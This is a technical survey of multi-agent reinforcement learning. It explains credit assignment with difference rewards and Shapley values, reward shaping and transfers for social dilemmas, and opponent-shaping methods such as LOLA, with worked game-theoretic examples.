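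VDN's fit still ranks the best pair of actions first in this game, but not in the three-action game with payoffs of 10, 6 and 4. If VDN learns from random play there, its best-fitting sum ranks the third action highest for both agents, so they receive 4, the same suboptimal outcome that the shared reward leads to.

### The Shapley value

The difference reward asks what the team would lose if one agent dropped out of the full team. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, asks the same about every smaller team as well. It needs a value v(C) for each coalition C (any subset of the agents), namely what that coalition would earn with everyone else absent or on a default action. For n agents, agent i's share is

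φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions C that do not contain i, and |C| is the number of agents in C. The second bracket is agent i's marginal contribution to C. The first is the fraction of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of C arrive before i. Equivalently, the agents join the team one at a time, each gets credit for what it adds on arrival, and the Shapley value averages this over all orders.

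The reason to prefer this formula is that no other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the value of the full team.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- Null player: an agent that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each agent's credit is the sum of its credits in the two.

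Difference rewards fail the first axiom because they don't always add up to what the team earned. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents each earn 4 alone and a third earns 1. The two stronger agents earn 11 as a pair, either of them paired with the third earns 8, and all three together earn 14. The difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15. The Shapley values are about 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, which add up to 14.

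The contrast is greater when agents can replace one another. Take a planner and two interchangeable workers, who earn 1 if the planner and at least one worker take part and 0 otherwise. Removing the planner costs the team 1, but removing either worker costs nothing because the other can do the job. The difference rewards are therefore 1, 0 and 0. The Shapley value looks at all six orders of arrival:

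| Order of arrival | Planner adds | Worker 1 adds | Worker 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, worker 1, worker 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Planner, worker 2, worker 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Worker 1, planner, worker 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker 1, worker 2, planner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker 2, planner, worker 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker 2, worker 1, planner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2/3** | **1/6** | **1/6** |

If the team had a second planner, every difference reward would be 0, although the team would still earn 1. The Shapley value would give each of the four agents 1/4.

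Giving the workers nothing does not mislead them, though it seems unfair. If the planner takes part and worker 2 works with probability q, worker 1 earns an average difference reward of 1 − q by working. This reward falls to zero only as q approaches 1 and worker 1's help becomes redundant.

### Stability and the missing condition

Several papers on Shapley credit also claim that it keeps the team together. The claim depends on the core, the set of ways to divide the full team's value so that no coalition gets less than it could earn by itself. In the planner game, the core contains only one division. The planner and worker 1 can earn 1 without worker 2, so their shares must add up to at least 1, which leaves nothing for worker 2. By the same argument, worker 1 gets nothing, so the planner must get everything. Under the Shapley split, the planner and one worker together receive only 5/6,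 so they would do better to leave.

Garrido-Merchán describes the same game as a market with one right glove and two left ones, and concludes that the Shapley value measures an agent's average contribution, while the core measures what it could demand.

The Shapley value always lies in the core of a convex game, one in which an agent's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition it joins grows. The planner game is not convex, because a worker adds 1 when it joins the planner alone but 0 when it joins the planner and the other worker. The game satisfies only a weaker condition, superadditivity, under which two separate coalitions never lose value by merging.

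Superadditivity is easy to confuse with convexity. *Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines a convex game by superadditivity together with the independence of coalitions, then cites the theorem to conclude that the Shapley value lies in the core. The planner game is a counterexample to that conclusion. *SHAQ* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) states its condition for coalitions with no members in common, which is again superadditivity, but its proof applies the condition to overlapping coalitions, which requires convexity. The *SHAQ* result does hold for convex games.

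Many team tasks are not convex, because convexity rules out redundancy. In one of SHAQ's test tasks, two predators must cooperate to catch a prey, for a reward of 10. If three predators surround a single prey, any two of them can earn 10, but all three together still earn only 10. To keep every pair from leaving, each pair would have to receive at least 10. The three pairs' shares would then add up to at least 30, which counts each predator twice, so the three predators would need at least 15 between them. They have only 10 to divide, so no division is stable and the core is empty.

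Li and colleagues use a different rule, the nucleolus, which makes the largest complaint of any coalition as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. A coalition's complaint is the amount it could earn alone minus the amount it receives. The nucleolus lies in the core whenever the core has any members, so it gives the planner everything, as the difference reward does. Li and colleagues use it to break a large team into small groups that each handle a subtask. They assume without proof that the nucleolus keeps this relationship to the core in games with many steps.

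Stability is irrelevant to most training runs, though, because one designer owns all the agents and none of them can leave. Garrido-Merchán therefore treats the core as a diagnostic there and prefers the Shapley value as a learning signal, because it always exists and changes smoothly as the coalition values change. But the missing condition does undermine another argument in the Shapley papers, which use the core to show that agents that each maximise their own credit will also maximise the team's reward.

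### A fair split can be a bad incentive

That argument can fail even when the game is convex. Suppose agent 2 can earn nothing alone, and agent 1 chooses which of two tools to bring. The first tool earns nothing for agent 1 alone but 10 for the pair, while the second earns 6 for agent 1 alone but only 8 for the pair. With two agents, agent 1's Shapley value is half of what it earns alone plus half of what it adds by joining agent 2. Agent 1 is therefore paid 5 with the first tool and 7 with the second, even though the pair earns less with the second.

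| Agent 1's choice | Agent 1 alone | Both together | Agent 1's Shapley value | Agent 2's Shapley value | Agent 1's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person tool | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| One-person tool | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

If agent 1's reward is its Shapley value, it brings the one-person tool, and the team earns 8 instead of 10. Both versions of the game are convex and each split lies in the core of its game, so choosing a stable split does not prevent this loss. With the difference reward, agent 1 makes the choice that earns the team 10.

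The Shapley value divides a given total fairly, but agent 1's choice changes both the total and the hypothetical earnings that determine its share. The agent gains by improving its position outside the team at the team's expense. This problem can grow with the size of the team. For a team of n agents, the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/n to agent i's marginal contribution to the full team, which is its difference reward. In a team of ten, the other nine tenths of the weight falls on contributions to smaller teams that never play.

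An equal split of the team reward would satisfy efficiency and be aligned, but Wang and colleagues show in the *Shapley Q-value* paper that it is just the shared reward divided by a constant.

### How far the Markov Shapley value escapes

The Markov Shapley value extends the Shapley value to games with many steps. It defines a coalition's value as the best long-run return the coalition could achieve from the current state. Two algorithms build on it. SQDDPG, from the 2019 paper, trains policies by gradient steps, and SHAQ is a form of Q-learning.

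The SQDDPG paper asserts that the team reaches its highest value if each agent maximises its own Shapley share. The two-tool example shows that this is not true in general. SHAQ excludes the example by assuming, in an appendix, that for each agent a single policy maximises its marginal contribution to every coalition it might join. Agent 1 violates this assumption because its best tool when alone is not its best tool in the pair. Wang and colleagues show that the assumption can hold by constructing a case with one agent and two marginal contributions that peak at the same action, but this is little evidence of how often real tasks satisfy it. They acknowledge that under this assumption the Markov Shapley value mainly makes credit fair and does not change any agent's best policy.

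In practice the algorithms may avoid the bad incentive for a less flattering reason, which is that the credits they learn need not be Shapley values. During training the whole team always acts together, so the data never show what agent 1 would earn alone. The learning rule only requires the credits to add up correctly:

sum of credits now ≈ team reward + γ × (sum of credits in the next state)

Many divisions satisfy this. When SHAQ gives suboptimal actions the same weight as optimal ones, it becomes VDN. Agent 1's credit in the two-tool game is then 10 minus a constant for one tool and 8 minus the same constant for the other, so it picks the better tool.

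SHAQ's equations also give every agent an equal share of the team's value, whatever its role, unless an agent acts suboptimally. In the planner game with optimal play, each agent gets 1/3, instead of the 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 split.

Some evidence suggests that the learned credits reflect contributions. In a pursuit task with three predators, the correlation between a predator's credit and its closeness to the prey (one divided by the distance) was 0.32 for SQDDPG and 0.13 for COMA. In a simple battle from the video game StarCraft, SHAQ assigned a credit of 0.84, which its designers regard as close to zero, to an agent facing away from the enemy and out of range. Closeness to the prey is a reasonable sign of usefulness, but nobody compared these credits with Shapley values computed from the actual rewards of every coalition.

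### The price of averaging over coalitions

Shapley values quickly become hard to compute as a team grows. In a team of n agents, the Shapley value of one agent requires its marginal contribution to 2^(n−1) coalitions, which is 4 in a team of three, 512 in a team of ten and 524,288 in a team of twenty. A difference reward requires only one marginal contribution per agent, regardless of team size.

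The usual remedy is to sample random orders of arrival, estimate what the agent adds to those ahead of it in each order, and average the estimates. SQDDPG uses one network for all coalitions and replaces the actions of absent agents with zeros. In a navigation task, sampling more orders sped up its learning but made little difference to the final result, so the other experiments used only one. SHAQ samples ten orders for the weights it puts on suboptimal actions, as a compromise between faster learning with few orders and steadier learning with many.

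Sampling brings back some of the noise that individual credit was meant to remove. In the planner game, one random order gives a worker a credit of 1 with probability 1/6 and 0 otherwise. This estimate is correct on average, but its standard deviation is 0.37, more than twice the true credit of 1/6. Averaging ten draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.12.

SQDDPG was tested on three StarCraft maps and learned to win only on the simplest. The SHAQ paper attributes this to the number of orderings SQDDPG has to learn, since it treats the same coalition in a different order as a new case. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), identifies a further problem with approximating marginal contributions directly and proposes a third algorithm, SMFPPO, to address it. Wang also applied SQDDPG and SMFPPO to voltage control in electricity networks.

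### Teams whose members change

All these methods assume a fixed team that the designer trains as a whole. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers teams that form anew for each episode, where the designer controls only some members. It turns the Shapley axioms into constraints on each agent's value estimate Vᵢ during learning, instead of computing the Shapley formula.

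For efficiency, they replace the team reward R with an individual one:

Rᵢ = R − Σ [ Vⱼ(s) − γVⱼ(s′) ]

where the sum runs over agent i's teammates j, and s′ is the state that follows s. They also add a penalty if the estimates do not add up to the team's value. For symmetry, they use networks whose outputs do not depend on how the agents are numbered. For linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity, they split the team's value into one part per coalition and match each part to a return measured over a different number of steps. The result is a weighted mix of short and long returns, much like a standard learning method called TD(λ). The match between coalitions and time spans is their own choice, which they justify by showing that, under certain assumptions, estimates become noisier both for larger coalitions and for longer spans.

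The efficiency rule avoids the bad incentive in the two-tool game. Agent 1 receives 10 − V₂ for bringing the two-person tool and 8 − V₂ for bringing the other, so it brings the two-person tool. The rule adds a discounted change in a function of the state to the team reward. This is a form of potential-based shaping, and it does not change the equilibria as long as the function stays fixed.

But the rule does not determine how to divide the 10. Agent 1's estimate settles when V₁ = 10 − V₂, and agent 2's settles when V₂ = 10 − V₁. These are the same equation, and splits of 5 and 5 or 9 and 1 both satisfy it. Wang and colleagues prove that estimates satisfying all the axioms are Shapley values, but in this game the split depends on the structure of the networks, which have no data on what either agent could earn alone.

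The full method is called a Shapley Machine. A variant without the efficiency axiom, the Banzhaf Machine, trains every agent on the whole team reward. It is named after the Banzhaf index, which gives all coalitions equal weight and whose credits need not add up to the total. When the unfamiliar teammates came from the same training algorithms with different random seeds, one version of the Shapley Machine did best in every scenario except the largest. When they came from algorithms not used in training, the corresponding Banzhaf Machine did about as well or better in most cases, so the efficiency axiom may make it harder to adapt to new kinds of partner.

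The method also does not fully solve the problem of the growing number of coalitions. It needs a different time span for each coalition, which in the largest scenario meant 511 spans in episodes of at most 150 steps. Wang and colleagues capped the number of spans at the episode length and name this as the main limitation of their approach.

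## The case for changing the payoffs

Accurate credit helps agents pursue a goal they already share. It cannot make a selfish agent cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns a higher reward, and even with it, hunting hare is still the safer choice in the stag hunt. Researchers who think the incentives are the problem change the rewards, in two easily confused ways. Some add a bonus that cancels out over a whole run, so every equilibrium of the original game remains. Others change the value of the outcomes, so a bad equilibrium becomes harder to reach or disappears.

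### A bonus that cancels out

A football team whose only reward comes from goals has little to learn from for most of a match. Its designer would like to pay for progress, such as moving the ball forward, but a simple bonus for forward passes would encourage players to pass the ball back and forth all game. Potential-based shaping pays for progress and takes the payment back when the progress is lost. The designer chooses a function Φᵢ that scores how promising each state is for agent i, and adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′

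Fᵢ = γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s)

Over a run from s₀ to s_T, the discounted bonuses form a telescoping sum, in which each term cancels part of the next:

[γΦᵢ(s₁) − Φᵢ(s₀)] + γ[γΦᵢ(s₂) − Φᵢ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φᵢ(s_T) − Φᵢ(s₀)

If final states have a potential of zero, the discounted sum of the bonuses is −Φᵢ(s₀), which no action can affect. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and a run passes through states with potentials 1, 2, 4 and 0. The bonuses are 0.8, 1.6 and −4, and their discounted sum is −1.

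Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that adding a potential-based bonus to a Markov game leaves its Nash equilibria unchanged, even if each agent has a different potential function. The bonus lowers agent i's value for every action in state s by the same amount, Φᵢ(s), so the agent's best responses stay the same. They also prove the converse, that a bonus of any other form may change the equilibria of some game, though not necessarily of every game.

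The guarantee requires the bonus and the learning algorithm to use the same discount factor, as Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) note in *SAT-MARL*. In most of their experiments on a simulated factory, they used 1 for the bonus and 0.95 for learning, so the intermediate potentials did not cancel exactly, but they judged the practical effect negligible.

### The same equilibria, but a different destination

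Shaping has no effect in a one-step game, because every action receives the same bonus. Devlin and Kudenko proved that shaping preserves a game's equilibria, but their experiments showed that in longer games it can change which one the agents reach.

Suppose each hunter in the stag hunt first walks to the forest (for stag) or the field (for hare) and then collects the usual payoff, without discounting. The designer gives a hunter in the forest a potential of 2. Walking there adds an immediate reward of 2, and the final step subtracts it. A Q-learner whose estimates start at zero then behaves like an unshaped learner whose initial estimate of the forest's value is 2. If both hunters go to the forest early in training, they meet and learn that stag is worth 4. If they keep missing each other, their estimates of the forest's value fall and they end up hunting hare.

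A potential that favoured the field would push the learners towards hare instead. Ritz and colleagues note that shaping can help or hurt performance depending on the potential, and Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, stress that shaping does not guarantee a more efficient equilibrium.

A designer can also add the shaping term Fᵢ to an agent's difference reward, which gives the agent both a less noisy signal and some guidance. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) tried this in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They also tried a version that uses the difference reward's counterfactual term as the potential, so that nobody has to design one.

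### Learning the reward from rankings

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) trains a network to produce the frequent rewards that a designer would otherwise have to write. Training alternates between the agents and the network. The agents first train on the network's reward, which fully replaces the original. The network then learns from pairs of short stretches of play to give more reward to the stretch that earned more of the original reward.

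Abboud and Gal prove that the Nash equilibria stay the same if, whatever the co-players' policies, the new reward ranks each agent's possible runs in the same order as the original. The proof assumes that the environment and the co-players are deterministic. Without that assumption, agents compare average payoffs, which depend on more than the ranking. If the stag hunt paid 10 instead of 4 for a shared stag, each hunter would still rank the outcomes in the same order, and both hunting stag and both hunting hare would still be equilibria. But stag would become the better choice when the partner hunts it with a probability of more than 30%, instead of more than 75%. A payoff of 3.1 would also preserve the ranking but raise the threshold to about 97%.

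In the experiments, up to 32 agents moved around a grid with obstacles and received a new goal whenever they reached one. Each waypoint on an agent's planned route was worth a reward of 0.01, given every 20 steps. With 16 agents learning independently, the total waypoint reward was 2,156 with ARMS, 1,307 with a hand-designed potential based on distance, and 1,213 without shaping.

Yet the 16 high-scoring ARMS agents together reached only about one goal every two episodes of 256 steps, because they had learned to collect waypoint rewards by stepping back and forth. This shows that a learned reward can reproduce a loophole in the reward it imitates. Much more exploration raised the total to about eight goals per episode. Abboud and Gal give goal counts only for ARMS, so we can't tell from these results whether it beats the other methods at the actual task.

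### Giving agents a stake in each other

The more radical approach changes the game. Peysakhovich and Lerer call an agent prosocial if it gives some weight x to its partner's reward:

Uᵢ = (1 − x)Rᵢ + xRⱼ

At x = 1/2, the agent's objective weights both rewards equally, which gives it the same incentives as receiving the pair's total reward. In the stag hunt, that total is 8 if both hunt stag, 3 if only one does, and 6 if both hunt hare. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, the expected total is 8q + 3(1 − q) when the agent hunts stag and 3q + 6(1 − q) when it hunts hare. Stag is therefore better when q exceeds 3/8, half the original threshold of 3/4.

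For any x, the threshold is 3(1 − x)/4, which falls below 1/2 once x exceeds 1/3. Stag then becomes the risk-dominant equilibrium, and the noisy learning rule that settled on hare in Garrido-Merchán's work would favour stag instead.

The effect on policy gradient is also large. Under the first section's assumptions of small, equal, simultaneous steps from random starting points, the chances of ending at stag are:

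| Agents that weigh both rewards equally | Starting points that lead to stag |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12.5% |
| One | 38% |
| Both | 72% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any stag hunt, the region of starting points that lead to joint hunting grows when either player becomes more prosocial. A developer who controls only one agent can therefore raise that agent's own long-run reward by making it less selfish. In their two-player experiments with a simple stag hunt, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

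One agent had less influence in larger groups. When five agents played in a star-shaped network, making the central one prosocial greatly improved the group's chances of cooperating, but one agent made little difference when they all played with each other. In a "weak-link" game, where each agent's effort lowers its own payoff and the lowest effort by any agent determines how good the project is, the group coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

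In both the weak-link game and the stag hunt, cooperating more can lower the group's total if only one agent does it. When all five agents in the weak-link game make the same effort, one that works harder lowers its own payoff without improving the project, so the total falls. When both hunters are hunting hare, one who switches alone to stag reduces the pair's total from 6 to 3. Both hunting hare therefore remains an equilibrium even when both agents maximize only the total.

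The prisoner's dilemma has no such obstacle, because each switch to cooperation raises the total reward, from 2 to 4 and then to 6. Suppose each agent passes a fraction x of its reward to the other. An agent facing a cooperator then gets 3 by cooperating and 4(1 − x) by defecting. An agent facing a defector gets 4x by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases once x exceeds 1/4, so it is strictly dominant and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

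Both agents have to be prosocial, though. If only one is prosocial at x = 1/2, it cooperates and receives 0, while its selfish partner defects and receives 4. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge this risk. They add that caring about others' rewards can make an agent's own signal noisier and slow its learning, and that an agent should stay selfish if its partner doesn't adapt.

### How much agents need to share

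Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask how much of its reward an agent can keep while cooperation remains the dominant choice. A reward transfer moves reward from one agent to another, so the total stays the same, whereas a prosocial preference changes only how one agent values an outcome. For the prisoner's dilemma above, they find that agents can keep anything less than 3/4 of their reward, which matches the threshold of 1/4 for the share they pass on.

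Agents in larger groups may have to give away more of their reward to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 and gives its co-players 3 to divide equally. If each agent divides what it gives away equally among the others, each of n agents can keep at most 3/(n + 2) of its reward, which is 3/5 in a group of three but only 1/4 in a group of ten. If each agent's cooperation benefits only one particular co-player, agents can direct their transfers to the agent whose cooperation benefits them, and each can keep 3/4 however large the group is. Willis and colleagues compute the best pattern of transfers with a linear program, but the number of constraints grows quickly with group size, reaching 5,120 for ten agents.

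Their guarantee also depends on their definition of a social dilemma, which requires every switch to cooperation to raise the group's total. The stag hunt used here doesn't meet that requirement. In their own version, two hare hunters receive only 1 each, and hunting stag becomes dominant once agents keep less than 2/3.

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimate the threshold experimentally for games with many steps. They first trained agents to be selfish, then made them share more and more of their rewards. In one seven-player game, the average group reward was 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. Sharing more brought no further improvement. Agents could thus keep about twice the 14% they would keep under an equal split. Each stage continued from the last, so extra training may explain some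 of the increase, but the levelling-off afterwards suggests that sharing mattered.

### Guilt, payments and contracts

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas*, make agents dislike unequal rewards. For two agents, the basic formula is

Uᵢ = Rᵢ − α max(Rⱼ − Rᵢ, 0) − β max(Rᵢ − Rⱼ, 0)

where α measures envy and β measures guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma, guilt of β = 1/2 reduces the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 4 to 2, so cooperating with a cooperator pays more. Mutual defection involves no inequality and remains an equilibrium. Guilt has turned the game into a stag hunt, in which cooperation is better once the partner cooperates with probability above 1/2.

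Envy can lead agents to punish defectors, though it doesn't make anyone cooperate by itself. Suppose a victim of defection has 0, the defector has 4, and the victim can give up 1 to take 3 from the defector. A selfish victim would not do this. A victim with α = 1 would, because the gap shrinks from 4 to 2 and its utility rises from −4 to −3. The defector is left with 1, less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. Envy thus gives an agent a private reason to enforce cooperation, which helps with the second-order dilemma of who will do the punishing. In the simulations by Hughes and colleagues, guilt helped agents keep a shared river clean, and envy helped in a harvesting game where they could punish one another.

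Agents can also learn whom to reward. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang, Li and colleagues give each agent a second function that sets how much to reward the others for their actions. A gift immediately reduces the giver's own reward, and it benefits the giver only if it changes what the recipient learns. Their method, LIO, therefore calculates how the gift will alter the recipient's next policy update and how the altered policy will affect the giver. In the prisoner's dilemma, a gift of 1.1 for each cooperative move is enough to make cooperation the recipient's best response. If both agents give this much, the gifts cancel out and each earns 3.

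In the Escape Room game, an agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but only if another agent first takes a penalty of 1 to pull a lever. Selfish learners tend to get stuck because the agent that pulls the lever receives only the penalty. Pairs of agents using LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others) learned to divide the roles, with one rewarding the other for pulling the lever.

Contracts make payments between agents binding. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let one agent propose payments that depend on the state and the agents' actions, and the others accept or reject them. A contract for the prisoner's dilemma could require an agent that defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2.5 instead of 4, and cooperating with a defector yields 1.5 instead of 0. Cooperation becomes dominant,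 and neither agent pays if both cooperate.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, if agents observe the full state and can write sufficiently detailed contracts, behaviour at every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one that remains an equilibrium from every point in the game) maximises the total reward. That reward may still be divided unfairly. The second agent expects 1 without a contract, so the first could propose a contract that gives it barely more than 1 and keep almost 5 of the total 6. Willis and colleagues raise the practical objection that agents may have to specify payments for every joint action in every state, whereas a reward transfer requires a single agreement before the game.

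### Who sets the payoffs, and who would accept them

A developer who trains every agent can set all of their rewards, and any developer can make their own agent prosocial without permission. Transfers and contracts between independent parties require a reward that all of them value and a way to enforce promises. Willis and colleagues suggest using legal contracts or smart contracts, the latter being programs that make the agreed payments automatically.

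Sometimes a central body can already change the payoffs, as a road authority does when it sets tolls. Mguni and colleagues propose that such a body simulate self-interested agents with reinforcement learning, observe the equilibrium they reach, and adjust the incentives within a budget until the outcome improves. They applied this to a logistics problem with 2,000 agents and to traffic in part of London. Their theory covers potential games, in which a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its policy. The central body must also know what the agents want, and the plan can fail if real people settle at a different equilibrium from the simulated agents.

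Whether agents would agree to a change depends on what they expect without it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who expect mutual defection would both agree, since they each get 3 instead of 1. But Willis and colleagues show that an agent may reasonably refuse in the game of chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. If it expects the other to give way, it can get 4 by defecting, compared with 3 under the agreement.

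A larger group also has a holdout problem. Take three agents, each of whom can earn 1 by defecting or give 1.5 to each of the others by cooperating. If all three sign a sharing agreement, each gets 3. If only two sign and share half their rewards with each other, those two still cooperate and get 1.5 each, while the third defects and gets 4. Each agent would therefore prefer that the other two sign without it. Having the agreement take effect only if everyone signs can prevent this, because an agent that refused would then get only 1.

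Agents with unequal stakes may still disagree about the terms of the transfers. Willis and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma in which one player's payoffs are three times as large as the other's. Mutual cooperation then gives the players 9 and 3, but the transfers that make cooperation dominant leave each with 6. The player with the larger payoffs still does better than the 3 it would get from mutual defection, but it could argue for a larger share. Willis and colleagues suggest Shapley values as one way to measure the fairness of such a division.

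### Incentives written by language models

Designing a useful bonus by hand requires a good understanding of the task, and recent projects give some of this work to pretrained models. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. In a simulated football game, the potential is the degree of match between a picture of the current state and a description such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". A second model selects the next description based on replays. Ma and colleagues report a higher win rate and play closer to human common sense. Because the bonus is potential-based, a poorly chosen potential can slow learning or steer it towards a worse equilibrium, but it cannot create a new one.

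*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) gives the language model more freedom. The model writes short programs that compute a separate bonus for each agent, and the bonuses need not be potential-based. It writes four programs, the system trains a new team with each, and the model receives the results and writes four more. The system selects the best program by the original task score alone, so it should reject a program that leads agents to collect bonuses and neglect the task.

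The method was tested in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup for a shared reward. In a layout where the cooks must hand ingredients to each other, deliveries rose from 1.6 per episode with the original reward to 5.15 with the best program from the second round. In an open but cramped kitchen, where the original reward already worked well, deliveries rose from 7.4 to 9.4.

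These gains may be partly luck. Each winner was the best of several training runs, and the published spreads show variation between test episodes, not between training runs. The comparison also includes no hand-written bonus, so it does not show that the language model designs better incentives than a person would. Selecting by the original score is a sensible safeguard when that score measures what the designer wants, as soup deliveries do. Selecting this way would not have ruled out the agents that stepped back and forth in the ARMS experiments, because their waypoint score was high. In a mixed-motive game there is no single task score to select by, so someone must first decide how much each agent's reward should count.

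## The case for learners that anticipate each other's learning

Trading programs owned by rival firms have no common owner to set their rewards and may have no way to enforce transfers or contracts. Training all the agents together is usually impractical, and Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (2025) that it is impossible when developers must build them separately. Advocates of opponent shaping therefore leave the payoffs unchanged, keep every agent selfish and have each one account for its effect on what its co-players will learn. Unlike agents in LIO, which account for this effect when choosing gifts, these agents can influence others only through how they play.

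### Looking one step ahead

The first method of this kind was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two agents' policies, and let ∇₁ and ∇₂ be slopes with respect to those weights. A naive learner treats its co-player as fixed and follows ∇₁V₁, the slope of its own value. A LOLA agent expects its co-player to take one naive step of size η,

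Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂

and maximises the value it will have after that step. If the step is small, this value is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁

The last term is what agent 1 gains from the co-player's step. Agent 1 can influence this gain because the slope that the co-player follows, ∇₂V₂, depends on how agent 1 plays. The LOLA update is therefore

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁) · (∇₁∇₂V₂)

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient. The second, the shaping term, multiplies how much agent 1 would benefit from a change in the co-player's policy by how far agent 1 can steer the co-player towards that change. The full derivative has a further term because ∇₂V₁ also depends on θ₁, but Foerster and colleagues dropped it to focus on shaping.

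In the first section's stag hunt, the co-player's slope is 4p − 3, where p is agent 1's probability of hunting stag. Hunting stag more often raises that slope, and agent 1 gains when the co-player hunts stag, so the shaping term is positive (16ηp). If both agents use LOLA with η = 0.05, they end at stag whenever their starting probabilities add up to more than 1.25, compared with 1.5 without LOLA. The share of starting points that lead to stag rises from 12.5% to 28%.

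### Why anticipation rewards reciprocity

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaping term is zero, because the co-player's slope is −1 whatever agent 1 does. When the game is repeated, agent 1 can change that slope by responding in each round to what the co-player did in the previous one.

Suppose that in a long repeated game agent 1 cooperates with probability c after the co-player has cooperated and d after it has defected. The co-player is a naive learner that cooperates with probability q in every round. With the payoffs used so far, each act of cooperation costs the agent 1 and gives its partner 3. The co-player's average payoff per round therefore has the slope

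3(c − d) − 1

with respect to q. If agent 1 ignores what the co-player does, c equals d and the co-player learns to defect. If c exceeds d by more than 1/3, the co-player learns to cooperate.

A naive agent 1 would never reach that point. Its slope is −q for c and −(1 − q) for d, so it learns to stop cooperating in both cases. LOLA adds 3η(3 − c + d) to the slope for c and subtracts the same amount from the slope for d. If all three probabilities start at 1/2 and η is also 1/2, the slope for c becomes 4 and the slope for d becomes −5. Agent 1 becomes more likely to cooperate after the co-player cooperates and less likely to cooperate after it defects. It ends with c = 1 and d = 0, which is tit-for-tat (copying the co-player's last move). The co-player ends up always cooperating.

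### What LOLA agents learned

Foerster and colleagues used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives each −2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator gets −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0% and scored −1.06 per round, while pairs of naive learners did so with a probability of 20.8% and scored −1.98. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, LOLA's figures were 66.4% and −1.17.

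Since cooperation depends on how agents learn, each owner's choice of learning rule is itself a game. These are the average rewards per round in a separate comparison, with the row agent's first:

| | Naive co-player | LOLA co-player |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **LOLA learner** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

LOLA is the better choice whether the co-player is a naive learner or another LOLA agent, so two selfish owners would both adopt it. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version, which anticipates a LOLA step instead of a naive one. Against a LOLA agent it earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 that LOLA earned, and they took this as an early sign that anticipation need not lead to an arms race.

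They also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a three-by-three grid. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when each agent had access to the other's weights, and about 60% when they had to infer each other's policies from play.

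### Where LOLA goes wrong

LOLA assumes that the co-player is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. This can lead to large losses in the game of chicken. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which each driver loses 100 if neither swerves, and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1. LOLA agents tended to go straight early on, which pressed most learning opponents to give way, but they averaged −85.96 against each other.

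One remedy is to make the assumptions consistent, which *COLA* does by training update rules that account for mutual shaping. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) instead restores the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped and moves between LOLA and a more cautious rule with better convergence guarantees.

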